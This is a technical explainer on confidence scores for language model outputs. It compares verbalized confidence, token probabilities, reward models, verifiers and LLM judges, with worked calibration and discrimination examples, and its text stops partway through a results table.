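# Reward Models as Confidence Estimators for Language Model Outputs, Alongside Verbalized Confidence

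## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely a language model's output is to be right, or good. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so developers need another way to decide which answers to trust. One way is to prompt the model to state how sure it is; researchers call the result verbalized confidence. Another is to use a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers usually build reward models to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers, but they can also use the same score as a confidence estimate.

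Suppose a user asks in which year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, and the model answers "1494". The system running the model has no answer key, but it can use a confidence score to decide what to do with the answer. In selective answering, the system shows an answer only if its confidence score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the answer or sends the question to a stronger model or a person. The sensible threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a wrong date matters little in a pub quiz but much more in a printed textbook.

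A model may also choose "I don't know" as one of its possible answers. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, distinguishes this from thresholding because a model learns to abstain during training, whereas an operator can apply a threshold to any score and change it at any time. Escalation also introduces errors, because reviewers make mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates business agents that either accept a result or pass it to a human, therefore counts the outcome of the review as part of the system's reliability.

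### Where the number comes from

Researchers draw on six main signals:

- Verbalized confidence: the confidence a model states in its own output text, as a number or a phrase. One prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) requests several guesses at once, each with a probability.
- Token probability: the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) this is the product $\prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root.
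- P(True): the probability a model gives to the token "True" when a second prompt presents the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct.
- Agreement between samples: the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. If eight attempts out of ten give 1494, the score is 0.8.
- A probe: a small classifier that someone has trained on the model's internal activations to predict success.
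- A reward model's score: for the most common type an unbounded number, such as 3.2 or −1.

The signals differ in the computation and access they need. Measuring agreement takes more computation than producing one answer, because the model has to write several. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that a probe takes less than generating one token. Some companies do not expose token probabilities, so *Just Ask for Calibration* had to estimate P(True) from how often the model answered "True" in repeated samples. Comparisons between signals also go wrong easily. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) requires both scores and the correctness label to refer to the same answer. A researcher breaks this rule by, for instance, using the token probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own.

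### Calibration, discrimination and their metrics

A test needs, for each answer $i$, the score $\hat p_i$ and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Most benchmarks already supply the label, yet *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Labels can also be wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a person reviewed 150 responses to factual questions and found 40 correct ones that exact text matching had marked wrong. The sample was not chosen to be representative, so it gives no overall error rate, but such mistakes affect every metric below.

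Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers that score 0.8, 80% should be right, and likewise for every other value:

$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its numerical values. A score can have either property without the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

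$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines as one whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score.

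AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random correct answer, with score $\hat p^{+}$, outscores a random incorrect one, with score $\hat p^{-}$, where ties count half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\hat p^{+} > \hat p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat p^{+} = \hat p^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The accuracy–coverage curve is closest to what an operator sees. For a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of answers the system shows and accuracy is the share of those that are right:

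$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]\, y_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]}$$

Many papers plot selective risk, $1 - \mathrm{Acc}(\tau)$, instead. The curve and AUROC work for any number that ranks answers, including an unbounded reward score, while ECE and the Brier score need values between 0 and 1. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) omits ECE partly for that reason.

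### A worked example with five answers

Suppose a language model gives five answers, three correct and two wrong. One scorer assigns all five a confidence of 0.9. Another assigns the correct ones 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the wrong ones 0.95 and 0.94. A constant guess of 0.6, the average accuracy, is a useful baseline.

| Scorer | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
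| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 (correct); 0.95, 0.94 (wrong) | 0.366 | 1 | 0.3575 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

For the scorer that always gives 0.9, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. The scorer with varied values ranks all six pairs correctly. But its average confidence is 0.966, and with ten equal bins all five answers fall in the top bin, so its ECE is 0.966 − 0.6 = 0.366. The two wrong answers, scored 0.95 and 0.94, account for nearly all of its Brier score.

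The perfect ranker has the worst ECE and Brier score, but an operator who knew the scores would still prefer it. With a threshold of 0.97, the system shows three answers, all correct (coverage 60%, accuracy 100%). At 0.95, it shows four, and accuracy drops to 75%. With a constant scorer, the operator can only show all five answers or none. The ranker's scores are also much easier to correct. Changing scores of 0.97 or higher to 1 and lower scores to 0 reduces its Brier score to zero on these five answers, while no relabelling of a constant score can bring the Brier score below 0.24.

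### Which decisions need a true probability

Some decisions need only a ranking. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so doubling every score doesn't change which answer it keeps. Similarly, if a team has time to check a hundred answers a day and picks the hundred with the lowest scores, doubling every score doesn't change which answers it checks.

Best-of-N requires ranking answers to one question, whereas the review queue requires ranking answers to different questions. Ren and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with four sampled answers per question from Google's PaLM-2. The model's pick was correct 58.3% of the time when it chose among lettered candidates and 59.1% when it judged each candidate separately with a yes or no. Across questions, however, the letter score had an AUROC of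 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while the yes/no score had an AUROC of 0.74. A letter's score depends on the other candidates in the list, so scores from different questions are not comparable. With GPT-3, neither score ranked answers across questions better than chance.

A decision that weighs costs needs a probability. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns $1 - \tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and silence earns nothing. If the answer is right with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

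$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau$$

so the system should answer when $p > \tau$. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces rules of this kind to work by Chow in 1970. At $\tau = 0.85$ a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The rule is only as good as the $p$ that goes into it.

Terven and colleagues tested the effect of correcting a confidence score without changing how it ranks answers. They took P(True) from Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 2,000 trivia questions, and fitted a two-parameter correction on 500 separate labelled examples. The correction left the ranking unchanged (AUROC 0.779 before and after) but cut the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, a system using the raw score released 71% of answers, over a third of them wrong, and earned −0.075 per question, which is worse than never answering. With the corrected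 score, it released 20% and earned +0.024. An operator could instead search for a better threshold on the raw score, but that also needs labels and must be repeated whenever the penalty for a mistake changes.

Calibrating P(True) did not make it more informative. At a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated score released only two of 2,000 answers. A separately trained selector with an AUROC of 0.852 released 21% at the same threshold, and 89% of those were correct. Calibration makes the threshold correspond to the accuracy the operator intends, but the number of answers that pass depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

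The Brier score has a direct link to these decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) takes the same payoff, $y - \tau$ for any answer whose confidence $c$ reaches $\tau$, and adds it up over every threshold from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[c \ge \tau]\,(y - \tau)\,d\tau = cy - \frac{c^2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,y - (c-y)^2\,\bigr]$$

The squared term is the answer's Brier score, so for a fixed set of answers, a lower Brier score means a higher average payoff for an operator who does not yet know how harmful a mistake will be and treats all thresholds as equally likely. For an operator who cares only about thresholds above 0.9, that part of the curve is a better guide than the Brier score.

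### Why ECE alone misleads

The constant guess of 0.6 in the worked example has an ECE of exactly zero, and this does not depend on there being only five answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give the general argument for a measure closely related to ECE. If a scorer always returns the overall accuracy, every answer falls in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy by construction. Such a score does not help in choosing which answers to show.

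Something close to this happens with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Verbalized confidence, after calibration, had an ECE of 0.037 and agreement between samples 0.070, so on ECE the stated confidence looks about twice as good. To see behind this they split the Brier score into three parts:

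$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is how far accuracy in each bin differs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the constant 0.9 in the worked example, the parts are 0.09, 0 and 0.24, which again give a Brier score of 0.33. In the Qwen data, agreement had twice the resolution of verbalized confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, calibrated verbalized confidence never rose above 0.5. It stayed near the average accuracy, which kept its ECE low.

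ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Using ten bins instead of fifteen lowered the probe's ECE on the same data from 0.050 to 0.034, enough to change the ranking in a close comparison. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), in which the company FuturixAI tests its own reward model, reports ECE but bases its comparisons on proper scoring rules.

A low ECE on one set of questions may not hold for a subset of those questions or for a different set. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Terven and colleagues fitted their correction on trivia questions, and it failed when they applied it to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the released answers should have been correct, but exact matching marked only 37% correct.

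### What the confidence is about

So far $y$ has stood for correctness, such as whether 1494 is the right year. Two other targets are common, and a score that is well calibrated for one target can be poorly calibrated for another.

A reward model trained on human choices between pairs of responses estimates which response people prefer. If one response scores 3.2 and another 1.7, the model predicts that people would choose the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that such scores are not probabilities that a response is correct. A reader might well choose a clear paragraph with the wrong year over a clumsy one with the right year. Some outputs, such as summaries of Reddit posts, have no single correct version and can only be judged by preference. Ren and colleagues also scored such summaries, taking their quality labels from a reward model that predicted human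 ratings with 71% accuracy.

Other scores estimate whether the model would succeed if it continued from a given point. *Mind the Generation Process* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability of reaching the correct answer given the text so far, which may be the question alone or the question with a partial or complete answer. For an unfinished answer, it estimates this probability by having the model complete the text many times and counting how often the final answer is correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses the same count to calibrate process reward models, which score each step of reasoning.

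Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, but its current attempt is wrong. The ideal score is 0 for this answer and 0.7 for the model's chance of solving the problem. Yang and colleagues show that the Brier scores for these two targets differ by exactly the variance of correctness across attempts, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A scorer that always gives 0.7 on this problem has a Brier score of 0 for the model's chance and an expected Brier score of 0.21 for single answers.

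The difference matters when a system has to decide how many attempts to make. Yang and colleagues predicted Qwen3-8B's chance of solving each problem in a mathematics set at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe they trained on the model's success rate, which read only the question. The difference also matters when a system decides whether to hand a problem to a stronger model halfway through. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) bases that decision on the weaker model's chance of eventually getting the answer right.

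## What a reward model's score measures

What a reward model's score means depends on its training labels and loss function. If developers trained the model on people's choices between responses, a score of 3.2 means little unless compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. If they trained it on answers marked right or wrong, a score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that the answer is right. A general language model prompted to assess an answer can also return a number between 0 and 1, but its developers may not have trained it to make that number match how often answers are correct.

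### Scores from pairs of responses

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into one number. They then collect prompts with two responses each, and people mark the response they prefer. Comparing two responses is easier than grading one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a rater who can't decide whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be sure which of two responses is safer.

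The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Strengths have to be positive, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual rewriting $p_i = e^{r_i}$, in which the score $r_i$ can be any number. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ this becomes

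$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choices people made, averaged over $n$ pairs of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\bigl(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\bigr)$$

A score gap of 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88. The pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if not.

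*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about annotators behind the formula. Every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator misjudges that value by some amount and picks whichever response looks better. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two misjudgements has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The curve that converts a gap into a probability is therefore an assumption about human error, and real choices can depart from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model doesn't allow for ties, and that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

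Reward modelling also extends the Bradley–Terry method beyond its original use. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the responses of two chat models, ranks the models by Bradley–Terry score. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models from 1.7 million votes, with over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately. The score must be estimated from features that the response shares with others in the training data.

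### Score gaps and human choices

If the Bradley–Terry model fits, people should choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time when the score gap is 2, and 73% of the time when it is 1. Anthropic tested this early on in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by comparing how often its reward models ranked pairs the way people had, at each score gap $\Delta$, with the curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. It concluded that the reward a model is trained to reach predicts how often people will prefer that model, if those people resemble the crowdworkers who supplied the labels and the scores stay within the tested range.

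The same paper found that accuracy fell when both responses scored above a threshold, and fell further as the threshold rose. Part of the drop may occur only because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, but best-of-N sampling has to choose among such responses. To put several reward models on one plot, Anthropic had to add a constant to each model's scores so that the models' average scores matched.

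A gap can also depend on which model wrote the responses. *CHARM* (2025) estimated how often one chat model would beat another, first from reward scores and then from Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. The reward models overvalued the responses of some chat models. A correction fitted on two chat models brought the reward-based win rates closer to the human ones, including for chat models not used in the fit. A reward model can therefore match human choices on average over its own test data while its scores still imply the wrong win rate between two particular chat models.

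### Why a single score has no fixed meaning

Suppose someone adds a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt. Zhao proves in one line that no preference probability changes:

$$\bigl[r(x,y^{+})+c(x)\bigr]-\bigl[r(x,y^{-})+c(x)\bigr] = r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})$$

The loss depends only on these differences, so it stays the same too. No amount of training data of this kind can determine $c(x)$.

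Take two prompts with two answers each:

| | Better answer | Weaker answer | Gap | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Each score for B is 3.6 lower than the corresponding score for A, and the two rows give the same loss. Yet a system that shows every answer with a score above 0 would show both answers to A and neither answer to B. The training comparisons contain no evidence about whether both answers to A are good and both answers to B are bad.

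*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* therefore recommends a further calibration step before using such scores for routing or safety decisions. The simplest version, Platt scaling, fits a single curve that maps scores to probabilities for all prompts. However, a single rising curve can't correct an offset between prompts, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The better answer to B, at −0.5, will always get a lower probability than the weaker answer to A, at 1.1.

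Subtracting an average helps only partly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends reward centering during training, which subtracts a running mean. This fixes the overall level of the scores but leaves the differences between prompts. An operator could instead sample several responses to each prompt and subtract their mean score. In the example, both prompts would then have scores of +1 and −1. This would remove the offset, but also any information about whether the model can answer the prompt at all. A score of +1 would mean that a response is better than the model's usual answer to that question, but the response could still be wrong if the usual answer is wrong.

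### What makes scores partly comparable

In practice, scores for different prompts are not arbitrary, because a network has one set of weights for all prompts. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$. The loss then depends on the weights only through

$$w^\top\bigl[\phi(x,y^{+})-\phi(x,y^{-})\bigr]$$

A feature with the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the question, cancels out of the comparison. If a feature always cancels and the developers penalise large weights, a common form of regularization, the penalty pushes its weight to zero. A feature that differs between responses, such as whether the text answers the question at all, gets one weight for all prompts, so it raises the score by a similar amount wherever it occurs. Deep networks don't separate features this cleanly. For example, technical vocabulary depends on both the topic and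 the response, so it can shift scores in one subject relative to another.

*InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten randomly chosen prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100 responses to that prompt. The relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt, so the same score could belong to a top response for one prompt and a middling one for another. Replacing each score with its rank would put all prompts on one scale, but it has the same drawback as subtracting the mean, because one response still ranks first even if all 100 are wrong.

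A more direct remedy is to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. If an annotator chooses between answer $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ and answer $y_2$ to prompt $x_2$, the predicted probability contains $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the constants no longer cancel. In the example, the scores predict that people would prefer the weaker answer to A over the better answer to B 83% of the time. If people mostly chose the answer to B, training would move the two sets of scores closer together.

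Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons also yield more accurate labels. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators frequently pick the wrong one. Assuming that quality is normally distributed, they calculate that annotators label 67% of pairs correctly at a baseline variance in quality and 84% at ten times that variance. Comparing across prompts increases the variance. In experiments with six base models and 40,000 simulated comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of 500 responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when each pair contained the best and worst of ten responses.

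The annotators in those experiments were existing reward models, which can score any pair of texts. A person would find it harder to judge whether a recipe is a better answer than an explanation of a tax rule. And picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt doesn't require scores that are comparable across prompts, so the experiments don't show how much cross-prompt training would help an operator who applies one threshold to all prompts.

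### Ratings on a fixed scale

Another way to give the score a meaning is to fix its scale in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability of each of the nine digits. The result is a distribution over ratings rather than a single number. For a pair of responses, the chance that the chosen one gets the higher rating is

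$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x)=\sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x,y^{+})\sum_{t<s} p(t \mid x,y^{-})$$

and training maximises its logarithm. Suppose one response gets an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 6 with probability 0.3, while the other gets a 7 or a 5 with equal probability. The first response wins whenever it gets an 8 and half the time when it gets a 6, which gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The final score is the average rating, here 7.4 against 6.0. A wide distribution can signal doubt, and one with two peaks can represent raters who disagree, neither of which a single number can show.

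Even on a bounded scale, training on preferences alone pushes the chosen response's rating towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1, so a good response that lost to a better one gets too low a rating. The paper therefore adds labels for absolute quality and trains the model to concentrate its probability on ratings 1 to 3 for bad responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. When both responses in a pair are good, their ratings then stay in the top range, and the model only has to learn which is better.

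Both steps reduced the calibration error in a test with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The ECE fell from 0.267 for the original model to 0.106 after preference training and to 0.052 with quality labels. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 81% and then 91%, so the low ECE can't be explained by a constant guess alone. But the test used RewardBench, a benchmark that the paper leaves out of one of its own averages because test items are known to have appeared in training data. The "good" label also covers more than factual accuracy. In a separate check, experts picked 100 good and 100 bad responses based on factual accuracy, helpfulness and how well each response followed instructions. A response that is good overall can therefore get a high rating even if one of its facts is wrong.

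### Verifiers

A verifier's training data consists of answers with a label $y_i$ of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In mathematics, developers can often produce the labels automatically by comparing final answers with a reference. The verifier returns a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log s_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose the verifier can't distinguish between the answers in a group, so it gives them all the same score $s$, and a share $p$ of them is correct. The average loss on the group is $-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$, which is lowest at $s=p$. The best score is therefore the share of correct answers, which is why the output approximates a probability. Shifting the scores away from this value now increases the loss. If half the answers in the group are correct, the best score is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Adding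 3.6 before the final sigmoid, the same shift that separated prompts A and B, raises the score to 0.97 and the loss to 1.83.

That result holds for the answers in the training data. Suppose half of those were correct, but the verifier now scores answers from a policy that is right only 20% of the time. The prior odds of a correct answer have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4. If correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same as before, a score of 0.8 (odds of 4:1) should drop to 0.5 (odds of 1:1). The verifier would still rank answers as well as before, but its scores would be too high.

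A reward model's score is not necessarily a probability when the loss compares pairs, even if the training labels mark correctness. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap between two scores then predicts which solution is right, but the zero point is as arbitrary as in a model of human preferences. They measured AUROC over one answer to each test problem, which requires comparing scores across problems. They also tested a second loss term that made the model's internal representations of correct solutions more alike and those of correct and incorrect solutions less alike. Adding it raised AUROC by about 0.05 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,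 by about 0.09 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five other sets. The labels were the same with and without the second term, so the improvement came from the loss.

The reverse combination also exists. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on preference data by treating every chosen response as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative example, without keeping the pairs together. Its output estimates the chance that a response wins a comparison with a typical alternative. In their simulations this classifier picked better responses than a Bradley–Terry model when annotators made many mistakes, while the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The choice of label and the choice of loss are separate, and together they determine what the number means:

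| Training labels | Loss on pairs | Loss on single responses |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices | The gap predicts which response people prefer | The score estimates the chance of winning a comparison |
| Correct or incorrect | The gap predicts which answer is correct | The score estimates the chance that the answer is correct |

### Judges and generative verifiers

A judge needs no training for the task. A developer can read its score in much the same way as P(True), usually for an answer that another model wrote. If the prompt asks for a yes or no, some probability still goes to other words, so the score uses only the two relevant ones:

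$$s=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Developers can also fine-tune a language model to produce such a verdict as text, which makes it a generative verifier. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose score is the probability of a special token meaning "no error". Fine-tuning on labelled examples trains this probability toward the same target as an ordinary verifier's score. If the model is only prompted, it gets no such training, and the score is just the probability it already assigns to the word.

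Many judges write a critique before they give a verdict. This can uncover mistakes that a quick yes or no would miss, but it makes the final token a poor measure of doubt, because the verdict mostly follows from the critique above it. The remedy is to sample $K$ critiques $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and average:

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{yes}\mid x,y,c_k)$$

Suppose five critiques lead to scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.02. Each score looks almost certain on its own, but the average is 0.60, and the doubt is visible only when the scores are compared across critiques.

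Ye and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2-Math-72B, an open mathematics model, judge 1,152 steps from solutions to 150 competition problems. They sampled ten critiques per step and computed the entropy of the averaged verdict, which is highest when yes and no are equally likely. This entropy separated the judge's correct verdicts from its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.68. When they asked the judge how likely its verdict was to be true, alongside ten alternatives, the AUROC was 0.33, worse than guessing. The judge was weak. About 79% of its verdicts were correct, whereas answering "no error" every time would have been correct for 89% of the steps, since only 129 contained an error. An AUROC of 0.68 on one model's verdicts is modest support for averaging ten critiques, which takes ten times the compute of generating one.

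Their test measured the judge's confidence in its verdict, which is easy to confuse with $s$, its score for the answer. If $s=0.05$, the answer is probably wrong and the judge's confidence in its verdict of "incorrect" is 0.95. An operator who wants to show only correct answers needs $s$, but needs the larger of $s$ and $1-s$ to decide which verdicts a person should recheck.

### Confidence from a judge's reasoning

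Many commercial judges don't provide token probabilities, and the probabilities that others provide can be useless. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) used judges that returned their analysis and verdict in JSON. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99% of the verdicts had a token probability above 0.999, whether or not they were right. The researchers instead looked for signs of doubt in the judge's written analysis.

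VERDI applies to judges that check claims against a source document. The judge is prompted to list the claims, check each one and then give an overall verdict. A program calculates three shares from this text: the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict, of claims on the majority side, and of quoted passages that occur in the source. It also counts total words, hedging words such as "however", negations and quotations. A logistic regression, fitted on verdicts that people have labelled as right or wrong, combines these seven numbers into a confidence score without another call to the judge.

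The researchers tested five judges on SummEval (whether summaries agree with news articles), FEVER (whether Wikipedia passages support a claim) and SciFact (the same for biomedical abstracts). The table gives AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with the token probability first and VERDI second:

| Judge | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 / 0.681 | 0.494 / 0.699 | – |
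| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 / 0.654 | 0.421 / 0.648 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 / 0.637 | 0.479 / 0.560 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 / 0.717 | 0.523 / 0.737 | 0.511 / 0.910 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none / 0.755 | none / 0.662 | none / 0.798 |

VERDI scores higher than the token probability wherever both numbers exist, but only VERDI had labelled examples to learn from. That matters most where the token probability scores well below 0.5, because anyone with labels could reverse it. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, the reversed token probability would score 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637. For GPT-4.1-mini on SummEval, VERDI would still lead, by 0.717 to 0.629.

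Much of VERDI's performance also comes from its simplest parts. On FEVER with GPT-4.1-mini, one word count, the number of negations, reached an AUROC of 0.718 alone, against 0.737 for the full method. On Indeed's own data, the four counts together did slightly better than all seven signals (0.843 against 0.832). But the counts don't carry over well to new kinds of text. A regression fitted on Indeed's data scored 0.517 on SummEval, close to guessing, although one fitted on FEVER still scored 0.761 on Indeed's data.

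VERDI is based on the idea that a wrong verdict often contradicts the reasoning before it, but this is true of only some errors. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the reasoning steps agreed with the wrong verdict. The steps can also disagree when the verdict is right. In one of the paper's examples, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant against the résumé, finds that two are accurate and one is made up, and answers that the text is inaccurate. One invented claim is enough for that verdict, but the two accurate claims lower VERDI's confidence in it.

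Qi and colleagues also compared VERDI with stated confidence on Indeed's data, asking GPT-4.1-mini for a number from 0 to 100. On whether claims about an applicant were accurate, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.716 for the token probability and 0.632 for the stated number. On whether a text promised too much, which a judge can't settle by looking up facts, the stated number was best at 0.735 and VERDI fell to 0.459. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, having a person review the least certain 17–23% of verdicts on three of these checks would have caught 71–88% of the mistakes. These results are useful for fact-checking against a document, but a judge that answers from memory has no source to quote, so it would lack some of VERDI's signals.

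### Preferred and correct

Suppose someone asks how often the hour and minute hands of a clock overlap in a day. One response reads: "The minute hand goes round once an hour and passes the hour hand once on each lap. A day has 24 hours, so they overlap 24 times." Another reads: "22, since they meet every 12/11 hours." The longer response is easy to follow but wrong, because the hour hand moves while the minute hand completes its lap, so each overlap comes a little over 65 minutes after the last.

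Suppose the shorter of two responses is correct, but 70% of annotators prefer the longer one. A scalar reward model that fits these annotators perfectly will score the longer response 0.85 higher, since $\sigma(0.85)\approx 0.7$. That gap is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of human choices, but it favors the wrong answer, and more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of the gap more certain. A perfect verifier would give the longer response 0 and the shorter one 1. Length and confident style can also raise a score for other reasons, but here the reward model correctly predicts what people choose.

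Preference labels carry information about correctness when annotators can and do check the answers, and when the paired responses differ in factual accuracy. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format and refusals but little about subtle factual errors. In the clock example, pairing the longer response, which is wrong, with a rude refusal would teach the model to favour the wrong answer.

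The paper on ordinal rewards reports scores for many models on two benchmarks that separate the two targets. PPE Preference tests agreement with human preferences, and PPE Correctness tests whether a model favours correct answers on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and programming. Four of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar reward model | 68.3 | 66.7 |
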